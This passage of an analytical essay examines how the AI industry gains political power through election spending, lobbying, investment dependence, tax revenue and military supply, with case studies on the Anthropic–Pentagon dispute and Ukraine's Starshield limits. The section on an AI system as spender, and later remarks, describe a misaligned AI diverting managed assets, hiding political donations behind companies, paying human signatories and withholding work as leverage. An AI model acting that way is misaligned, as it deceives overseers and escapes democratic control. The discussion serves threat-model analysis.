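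A high win rate can be just as misleading. Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, says it backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Donors can also gain influence from races they lose. A legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill in 2027 knows that Bores's opponents spent more than $8 million against him. If she drops the idea, the industry has influenced policy without spending more, and no campaign-finance record will show it. Donations to candidates who are certain to win don't change who sits in Congress, but Kalla and Broockman's result suggests that they help the donor get a meeting.

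However, lawmakers become less afraid of a threat if it fails in public. White attributes much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, but in 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, and he still won. White thinks lawmakers now have much less to fear.

Public attention is a further difficulty for the AI industry. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on technical questions that the public ignores, and does much worse once the public takes an interest. Spending on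 elections can itself create that interest, as Bores thought the fight over his seat had done for AI.

A better test of the industry's influence will be whether the new Congress passes a national law that overrides the states, because getting a law passed is harder than blocking one.

### If the spender were an AI system

All the large donors in these elections were people or organisations run by people. If owners keep control of an automated economy, this would stay true, and the main change would be richer donors. An AI system spending for its own purposes would face different obstacles.

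Lack of money would probably not be an obstacle for an AI system trying to buy political decisions. A system that managed $1 trillion of assets and diverted 2% in one year would have $20 billion, more than the roughly $16 billion that all candidates, parties and outside groups spent on the American federal elections of 2024. But "Data Center Darline" suggests that voters would respond badly to a candidate known to be backed by an AI acting for itself, so the system would need to hide its part in the spending.

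American campaign law makes that somewhat difficult, because super PACs must report their donors and nobody may give money in another person's name. Software is not a legal person, so it could not lawfully donate on its own account, but it could donate through a company it manages. The public record would correctly name the company as the donor but would not show that no human had chosen the candidate. The company's directors could find out only by asking why the money had gone to that candidate. A donation from a company with no members, of the kind Shawn Bayern describes, would be even harder to trace to a human decision, if a court ever accepted such a company.

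A misaligned AI system could make its money harder to follow by routing it through companies, as human donors already do. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

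An AI system that spent money on politics would still need people to sign documents. A political committee cannot raise or spend money without a treasurer, who signs its reports and can face penalties if they are false. Plenty of people will sign a form for a fee, so this requirement would not stop a rich system for long. But every signatory is a potential witness, and a system that paid for influence in hundreds of races would need many of them.

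The rules on lobbying have a wider gap. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays to contact officials and who spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. A program is not an individual, so a company whose software made all its calls and wrote all its letters could argue that it had no lobbyists to register. A court might well reject that argument, but Congress could settle the matter by amending the definition.

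AI also makes the work of lobbying much cheaper. Lobbyists spend much of their time reading bills, drafting amendments and writing to officials, and an AI system could do this for every bill in all fifty states. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested one part of the job in 2020, when they sent letters to about 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, wrote the others. The response rate was only about two percentage points lower for GPT-3's letters.

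Getting a reply to a letter does not mean winning a vote. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Campaigns funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million of these in favour of repeal, and one college student had submitted more than 7 million against it. The commission repealed the rules, but its majority had favoured repeal from the start.

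If letters cost almost nothing to produce, officials would learn less from them. They would still have little time, so they would probably rely more on signs that are harder to fake, such as a donation, a personal acquaintance or a room full of actual constituents. This would favour people with money over people with only a good argument. An AI system would benefit only if it had money or humans willing to turn up for it.

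Officials could also use AI to sort the letters, which would give the AI influence without any payment. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and they want researchers to track AI's role in lobbying. If a company's AI drafts an amendment and a copy of the same model summarises it for a legislator, the copy may have the same blind spots, or leave out something that the company's AI put there on purpose. The legislator still casts the vote, but she may need someone on her staff who can read the amendment without the AI's help.

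## How states come to depend on those who invest and pay taxes

Investors can influence governments without lobbying, because governments fear losing investment, jobs and revenue. This influence is called *structural power*. For example, a legislator who expects a new tax to close a factory in her district may drop the idea, even if the factory's owner hasn't heard of it. An AI system with structural power could influence policy without having to hide donations or find a treasurer to sign for them.

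### Lindblom's prison

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of structural power in "The Market as Prison" (1982). A government in a market economy cannot order anyone to build a factory or hire staff. Owners do these things when they expect a profit, so a reform that lowers expected profits leads some of them to invest less. Unemployment then rises, and voters blame the government. This can happen without anyone planning or wanting it. A manager may cancel an expansion only because a new pollution rule would make it unprofitable. Politicians who foresee the job losses may never propose the rule.

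Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, uses Lindblom's account to explain why no party would double the minimum wage overnight, though some voters would like it. On this account, parties expect that firms would respond by dismissing workers and moving their capital abroad. Lindblom concluded that no market society can be fully democratic, although he also observed that democracy has never arisen without a market.

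"Prison" is a strong word, since governments have introduced minimum wages and pollution limits despite their dependence on investors. The statistical evidence also points to a weaker effect. *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank 1992) studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. It found that low business investment went together with cuts in corporate taxes, especially during economic crises, but the effect was small.

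Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* explains that Lindblom thought business leaders make many decisions with large effects on society that neither the market nor customers force on them. If an AI system made those decisions, officials would have to consider how it might react to a new law.

Fear of losing investment mainly deters governments from passing laws that reduce profits. Suppose a country passed a law that was harmless to business but inconvenient for the aims of an AI system that manages investments. If the system stopped investing there, its owners would lose money and a competitor could take the business. The threat to stop investing would be much stronger if the competitor used the same model, which might also refuse to invest.

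### Taxes that need not reduce investment

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, formally modeled this kind of argument and found part of it false. Owners can either spend their profits or invest them. They invest if the extra spending they can do later is worth the wait. An ordinary tax on profits makes waiting less rewarding, so they invest less, as Lindblom would expect. But a government can instead tax only the profits that owners take out to spend, and leave reinvested profits untaxed.

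Suppose an owner has $100 of profit, can earn 10% a year by investing it, and pays a 40% tax on whatever she takes out. She can take the money now and spend $60. Or she can invest the full $100, take out $110 next year and spend $66. That is 10% more than $60, so she gets the same reward for waiting as she would without any tax. If r is the return and t the tax rate, the tax cancels out:

(1 − t)(1 + r) / (1 − t) = 1 + r

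The government can give the revenue to workers without reducing the owner's incentive to invest. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that, with suitable taxes and transfers, investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between workers and owners.

Getting them in place is harder. Suppose there is no tax today, but the legislature is debating a 40% tax that would start next year. The owner can now spend $100 today or $66 next year, so she takes her money out at once. In general, if the rate is t₀ now and she expects t₁ later, each dollar of spending she gives up today buys her

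(1 + r)(1 − t₁) / (1 − t₀)

dollars later. An expected increase makes this smaller, so investment falls while people are waiting for the tax, even though the tax would do no harm once it was in force. The government suffers the fall first and gets the revenue afterwards, possibly after an election. Howitt and Sinn (1989), in *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation*, found that when people foresee changes in the rate, a tax of this type can distort investment more than an income tax.

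A surprise tax would avoid the problem, but legislatures rarely pass taxes without debate, and owners who have been surprised once will expect another surprise. Governments have a better chance of avoiding the problem if they set the tax before most of the profits exist, which is an argument for taxing AI early.

Such a tax may still be possible when capital can move abroad. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found that mobility tightens the limits on governments only when investors expect taxes to rise. However, their result requires the right kind of tax, and real companies can move their profits on paper. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, note that AI companies can transfer ownership of digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. They propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, which a government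 would collect where the customer is, since a company can move its patents abroad more easily than it can move its customers.

The model also assumes that owners eventually want to spend their profits, which may not be true of a misaligned AI system. If the system diverted assets to build data centres for its own projects, it would be reinvesting everything, and a tax that exempts reinvestment would collect nothing from it. The government would then have to either tax the returns, which does discourage investment, or distinguish useful investment from the system's own projects.

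### The bank rescues of 2008

In the autumn of 2008, governments had to rescue large banks to keep the financial system working. The United States put $125 billion into its nine largest banks and let their chief executives stay. Britain put $111 billion into two banks, fired their chief executives and told other large banks to raise private money. Six years later, American taxpayers had made $8–10 billion on the investment, while British taxpayers had a book loss of about $14 billion. Most commentators had thought that the American rescue was a gift to the banks and that Britain had been tougher.

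Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, attribute the difference to what the banks stood to lose. The American government made even its healthy banks accept public money. In return it received warrants, which gave it the right to buy shares later at a low price fixed during the crisis. When the banks recovered, taxpayers shared in the gain. The British government also wanted a plan that covered every large bank, but HSBC refused to take part.

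HSBC did only about 20% of its business in Britain, so British regulators could do limited damage to its future. Culpepper notes in *The economic footprint of its banks helped the US* that JP Morgan earned more than 70% of its revenue in the United States and Wells Fargo earned all of it there. Neither could risk antagonizing American regulators. By Emerson's rule, HSBC's advantage came from how little it needed Britain. A bank that was equally important to the British economy but had nowhere else to do business would have had to give in.

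HSBC's refusal is what we would expect if leverage depends on both sides' alternatives. The profit and loss figures are weaker evidence, because Britain put its money into two very weak banks, Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, and might have lost money under any plan. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016), Culpepper also warns against treating structural power as automatic, because states and firms can each decide how to use the other's dependence.

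Woll (2016) compared bank rescues in several countries and concluded that the financial industry's structural power was strongest where it remained collectively inactive. Where banks failed to organise a joint solution, the government had to pay to stabilise the economy. Likewise, many separate AI systems that each cut investment for ordinary business reasons could put a government under as much pressure as if they had coordinated.

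### AI's weight in the American economy

AI companies and their investors already have some structural power in the United States, because their investment accounts for part of the country's economic growth. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while business investment grew at 12.7% and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%. The economist Dean Baker attributes the growth in investment almost entirely to AI (*Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, 2026). *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports an estimate that AI accounts for about a third of all growth. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (*Apollo Economist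 Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, EconoTimes, 2026).

These figures exaggerate what the country would lose if the spending stopped. American companies import many of their computers and chips, and economists subtract imports when they calculate GDP. The economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that the spending and the imports were about equal in the third quarter, so they roughly cancelled out. Baker adds that data centres are taking builders and chips away from other kinds of investment, some of which might recover if AI companies built less.

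A fall in share prices could do more harm, because gains on shares are, in Baker's view, driving the growth in consumer spending. Lenders are also at risk. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) will more than double their AI-related bond issues in 2026, to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the companies' potential exposure is slightly more than $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees.

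Share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about how AI companies would finance themselves, whether their spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction. According to the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (2026), the Bank of England thought that shares still looked expensive on some measures after the falls.

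The Democrats had not yet passed anything, or even taken control of Congress. If fear of what they might do contributed to the fall, it is an example of the cost that Przeworski and Wallerstein expected a policy to have before it starts. But nobody can say how much of the 5.5% was due to the election, because investors had good reasons to worry about AI companies under any government.

Structural power did not protect the industry in the local ballot measures on data centres, nearly all of which it lost. Local voters may have had little reason to fear hurting the industry, because they would pay for a new data centre through higher electricity bills while most of the gains on AI shares would go to people elsewhere. A member of Congress from the same area has more reason to worry about a national fall in share prices, since voters everywhere might blame her party.

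A crash could also reverse the relationship. A hyperscaler that could not pay its debts might need a rescue, and the government could demand shares or conditions in return. American AI companies would then be in roughly the position of Wells Fargo, because much of their computing capacity is in the United States and they depend on American law. The government could also threaten their supply of electricity and chips, which *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists among the strongest means states have against AI companies.

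Smaller countries have less leverage over companies. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, where technology contributed 17.7% of GDP in 2024, and where a global company could resist strict oversight just by threatening to leave. Such a company's bargaining position in Singapore is more like HSBC's. Once it has built a data centre, however, it cannot move the building, so it can mostly only threaten to build the next one elsewhere.

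### States that live on oil

Governments also depend on people for taxes. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that rulers extended political rights partly because they needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight. Some autocracies invested in education because they needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues consider this investment one cause of the later transitions to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan.

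Automation would weaken this dependence. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly people reduce taxable work when the tax goes up. Labour receives about 60% of American income, so α is about 0.4. If ε is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of GDP. If automation raises α to 0.9, the maximum falls to about 10%. The state would have to raise the rest from other sources, most obviously taxes on AI companies or on the use of their models.

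Political scientists have studied a similar situation in *rentier states*, which are funded by income from resources such as oil instead of by taxes on their citizens. A government with enough oil money doesn't need its citizens to consent to taxes. It can buy the loyalty of powerful families and pay a large police force. It also has less reason to build the tax offices it would need to raise revenue without oil. Kulveit and colleagues infer that a state funded by AI profits would likewise have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

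Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments spend heavily on public services, so Irwin and colleagues take the analogy too far when they write that most citizens of such oil states live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia shows instead that people can live comfortably while having little say in how their country is run. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people become richer while losing influence.

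The rentier argument also creates a problem for Tom Davidson's plan to tax AI and give the money to people. Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution makes up for lost wages only by making people depend on the state, at a time when the state depends less on them. Citizens would lose economic leverage over the government, which would gain leverage over them because it could stop their payments.

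Alaska provides a small test of this objection. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, and Alaska's supreme court ruled that he could. The cut was unpopular, and Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. The government could reduce the payments, as the objection implies, but residents could still punish a politician for it because they had votes. They also had jobs and access to federal courts, and we can't take either for granted in the AI scenario.

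### Whether oil weakens democracy

The analogy is only as strong as the evidence that oil revenue makes governments less answerable, which political scientists dispute. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to compare each country's democracy score with its oil exports relative to its economy five years earlier, allowing for income and other differences. Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross estimated that oil dependence as high as Kuwait's or Nigeria's would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. He found some support for three causes: low taxes and generous spending, larger security forces, and slow growth of the industrial and service jobs that often accompany democratic change.

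Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing different countries can mislead. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries, leaving oil as most of its exports. Bad government would then explain both the oil dependence and the lack of democracy. They therefore followed up to 168 countries between 1800 and 2006 to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They also compared oil producers with countries in the same region that had little oil. They found no tendency towards authoritarian rule, and in many of their tests resource income went together with more democracy.

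Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that analysing the long period as a whole obscures a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, but nationalisations and new contracts transferred it to governments. When Andersen and Ross analysed the later years separately, they found that oil wealth made autocracies less likely to become democratic.

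Their reply is persuasive, because the rentier argument is about money that governments receive, so a country whose oil enriched foreign shareholders is a poor test of it. Dividing a dataset after seeing the results can often produce a pattern by chance, but the change in who received the profits is an independent reason to divide this one in the 1970s.

Even so, the reply supports only part of the inference about AI. It shows that oil helps autocrats stay in power, not that it turns democracies into autocracies. Norway was a firmly established democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it still is. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so much of the new revenue would go to a country that already holds elections. The evidence gives more reason to worry about countries whose governments don't have to win elections and currently need their people mainly for their work.

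### Who gains what citizens lose

If oil does free Saudi Arabia's rulers from their citizens, the royal family gains power because it controls the state-owned company that runs the wells. Citizens' loss of leverage over the state therefore does not show that the source of the state's revenue has gained any, since oil cannot bargain over laws. By Emerson's rule, a source of revenue gives someone power over the state only if they can withhold the revenue and the state cannot soon replace it.

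A state that owned its AI systems and could control them would be like the Saudi royal family. Its officials would no longer need taxpayers, and no supplier could threaten them. If hundreds of private companies provided the revenue instead, citizens would still lose leverage, but no single company would gain much, because the government could do without any one of them. The companies would still have structural power as a group, since a tax that alarmed them all could lead them to cut investment everywhere at once.

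Unlike an oil well, a misaligned AI system could stop working for its own reasons. If it did most of a country's work, the state might be unable to replace it soon. However, openly making demands would reveal that the system was misaligned, as in the port example.

Ireland shows how far a few taxpayers can influence a state. Three companies have recently paid more than a third of its corporation tax, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's independent budget watchdog. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, one of its largest foreign investors. Partly to protect its reputation with foreign investors, the Irish government spent eight years in court beside Apple, arguing that the company did not owe the money. The European Union's highest court ruled against both in 2024, and Ireland had to collect the tax.

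## When an army depends on a private supplier

Premise 4 holds that control of resources also brings command of armed force, or safety from it. The easiest way for a company to gain either is to supply something an army needs and threaten to stop, because it doesn't have to recruit or persuade any soldiers. An army that loses its communications during a battle may have only minutes to replace them, whereas a state that loses a large taxpayer has months to find other revenue.

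### How much a threat to stop is worth

As in the port example, the strength of the threat depends on how much the army would suffer without the supply, how long it would need to find a replacement, and what the state could do to the supplier in the meantime.

Suppose that a company runs the software that plans an army's deliveries of fuel and ammunition. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The company threatens to switch the software off unless the government drops a tax that would cost the company $1 billion. Each day without the software would cost the army $50 million. If the army needs 180 days to replace it, refusing the demand would cost

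180 × $50 million = $9 billion,

so dropping the tax looks cheap. If the army has a tested replacement that it can install in five days, refusing costs only $250 million, and the government can keep the tax and let the company go. The company has lost its leverage, though its software is as useful as it was before.

Retaliation can have the same effect even when replacement is slow. If the government could cost the company $3 billion by cancelling its other contracts and prosecuting its directors, the company would probably never make the threat just to save $1 billion.

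In a real war, much of the harm from losing a supplier can come in the first hours, so multiplying the days without service by a fixed daily harm is too simple. Five days without communications during a retreat could be worse than 180 days without them in a quiet winter. A supplier that can stop its service instantly may therefore have leverage even over an army that could replace it within a week.

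Not every supplier can stop an army from using its product. In Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026), the writer Sharon Weinberger points out that nobody has to ask the head of Lockheed Martin for permission to use its jets. Daniel Newman, who runs a technology research firm, adds that armies now subscribe to capabilities they used to buy, and that "subscriptions come with a landlord". This slightly overstates the difference, since air forces that own Lockheed's F-35 still rely on the company for spare parts and software. But an air force with a full stock of parts can still fly its jets the next day if their maker objects to the war, while a satellite terminal stops working as soon as the operator disconnects it.

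### Maven and the military cloud

The American military has moved a long way towards subscribing. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the military's reliance on technology companies for AI to Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to find targets faster. Google was the main industry partner but withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. The data analytics company Palantir soon took over the contract, and the work continued.

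Palantir would be harder to replace now. Its Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, gathers data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and uses AI to make recommendations about targets. American forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. A new supplier would have to rebuild the platform, move the data and retrain its users.

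Cloud computing creates a similar problem. Toh and Mullins report that the military sometimes relies so heavily on one vendor that it has little freedom to switch. Their example is a Navy cloud that cannot leave Microsoft's Azure without being rebuilt. They want the government to restore its own capacity to run the most important parts, especially the data systems, and to accept the extra cost. In terms of the example above, the government would be paying in advance for a shorter replacement time.

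Neither Palantir nor Microsoft has publicly threatened to cut off the American military. Two disputes in 2026 give better evidence of what happens when a supplier and an army disagree.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and it became the first model of its kind on classified military networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without a human deciding on each attack.

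In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

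Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous to use and that the country could not do without it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

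The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. He threatened criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

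The law that Hegseth cited in his letter to Anthropic defines a "supply chain risk" as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon wrote its 2012 instructions with foreign intelligence services and terrorists in mind. Hegseth signed Anthropic's formal designation as a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

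### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The record gave no reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She also said that the Pentagon could choose another supplier whenever it liked.

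The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law, citing the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable because an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

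Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic under one law, while Lin's ruling blocks both the ban across the rest of the government and the order to contractors.

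### Removing Claude

The Pentagon had alternatives from the start. In the summer of 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. OpenAI announced a new deal within hours of the break with Anthropic in February. By June the Pentagon was testing models from all three companies for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain and describes an intimate relationship between the military and all four companies.

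Switching still took a long time. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to finish the classified part of the switch within weeks. But on 26 October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited earlier reports of trouble removing Claude from critical systems. Even on the officials' schedule, replacement would take about seven months. The United States was at war with Iran during that time, and Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude was supporting operations there when the Pentagon made the designation.

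Anthropic failed to get the contract it wanted for two main reasons, even though seven months should have given it a lot of leverage by the calculation in the invented example.

Anthropic had little it could withhold quickly. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it has delivered a model it cannot access it, change it, shut it down or read what soldiers type into it. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms with no technical enforcement. The government eventually dropped its claim about a backdoor, though it still argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery. Like a jet, and unlike a satellite link, a delivered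 copy of Claude keeps working if the supplier withdraws. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next model, but the old one would take months to fall behind.

The other reason is that the government could hurt Anthropic badly. The company told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic also never threatened to cut off supply, and by offering to help with the transition, it gave up most of the leverage it might have had from being slow to replace.

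Anthropic succeeded in one respect, because the Pentagon never obtained its consent to the two prohibited uses. The government also could not easily ignore its products. In April, weeks after the government called Anthropic a security risk, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. But Toh and Mullins think that the Pentagon's deals with rival companies appear to give it more control over how it uses those companies' models. Anthropic's refusal may have only delayed the uses it objected to, or shifted them to another company's model.

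### The speed limit on Ukraine's drones

Ukraine was in a much weaker position when it lost part of a service in October 2026, because its supplier was a foreign company and Ukrainian law gave the government almost no power over it. The supplier was SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Musk controls, which runs two services on the same kind of satellites. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* describes Starlink as the commercial version and Starshield as a military product licensed to the American government.

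Ukrainian forces use Starlink mostly for communications. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that drone pilots use Starshield to steer interceptors into Russia's jet-powered attack drones and to strike depots and command posts up to 125 miles behind the front.

On the night of 13–14 October, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection when they moved too fast. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) gives the usual threshold as 160 km/h, though some Ukrainian sources reported trouble at 110–120 km/h. Ukraine reported that drones were stopping in mid-flight and falling. By 15 October its defence ministry said the service worked again on moving vehicles and aircraft, but only up to 160 km/h.

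That cap halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. Slower drones are easier to shoot down. They are also of little use as interceptors, because even Russia's older propeller-driven Shahed drones can fly at about 185 km/h, and the jet-powered ones are much faster.

RFE/RL's *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister* reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Yevheniy Khmara, announced that Starlink had returned to its normal speed. Associated Press' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026) dates his announcement to 24 October.

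On 12 November, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that a speed cap of 161 km/h (100 mph) on Ukraine's Starshield links had been back for several days, along the whole front and in the occupied parts of the country (Reuters, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*, 2026). The first cap had lasted ten days, and nobody in Washington would say who had ordered it (Zoria, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, 2026).

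In the latest account, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026), a senior member of the Ukrainian military said on 27 November that the speed limit applied only over territory that Russia occupies. Zelensky had confirmed to the BBC that restrictions remained there. Either the restricted area had shrunk since 12 November or the earlier description was too broad. The limit still mattered a great deal, because Ukraine's medium-range strike drones, such as the FP-2, which can carry 200 kg for up to 700 km, have to cross that territory to reach their targets. A second military source said that some missions had suffered extremely high losses and that commanders had cancelled others.

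### Who gave the order

Everyone who could have imposed the cap has denied it or blamed someone else. In October, Reuters cited two American officials and one Western official who said the White House had told the Pentagon to limit Ukraine's access, though they could not say who there was responsible. A senior American official replied that Trump had never made such a request, which leaves open whether somebody else did. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction" and said it did not control SpaceX.

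Musk said that Starshield belongs to the American government, so only the military or the president could limit it. He took responsibility for a restriction on Starlink, the civilian system, which he accused Ukraine of using for lethal attacks in breach of the terms of service. This has added to the confusion. When the Starshield cap returned in November, SpaceX told Axios that it had changed nothing, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026). Zelensky said that the company had blamed a technical issue, and that he did not believe it.

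The cut-off was probably deliberate rather than a technical fault, because it comes at exactly 100 miles an hour and by late November applied only on the Russian side of the front. The decision more likely came from the White House than from SpaceX, because the American government buys and licenses Starshield and three officials said the White House was responsible. But the officials spoke anonymously, and the evidence would also fit a decision inside SpaceX. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, announced an investigation into the Pentagon's part in the October cap.

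Nobody has publicly explained the purpose of the cap either. It coincided with reports that American officials were pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries and privately threatening to withhold intelligence about missile launches. If the cap was part of that campaign, it was leverage in the strict sense, a way to get Ukraine to agree to something. It was not leverage in that sense if its only purpose was to prevent strikes in occupied territory, since that did not require Ukraine's agreement.

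In either case, Ukraine had few ways to respond. The harm began the same night, and no other network could take over quickly. Eutelsat's OneWeb, the nearest alternative, has about 650 satellites, while SpaceX has many thousands. The European Union does not expect its planned constellation to be ready before about 2030. Poland pays tens of millions of dollars a year for Ukraine's Starlink service, according to Newsweek, but the sum is too small for a threat to stop paying to give it much leverage over SpaceX. Zelensky could only appeal publicly to Musk and the American government.

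### Weaponized interdependence

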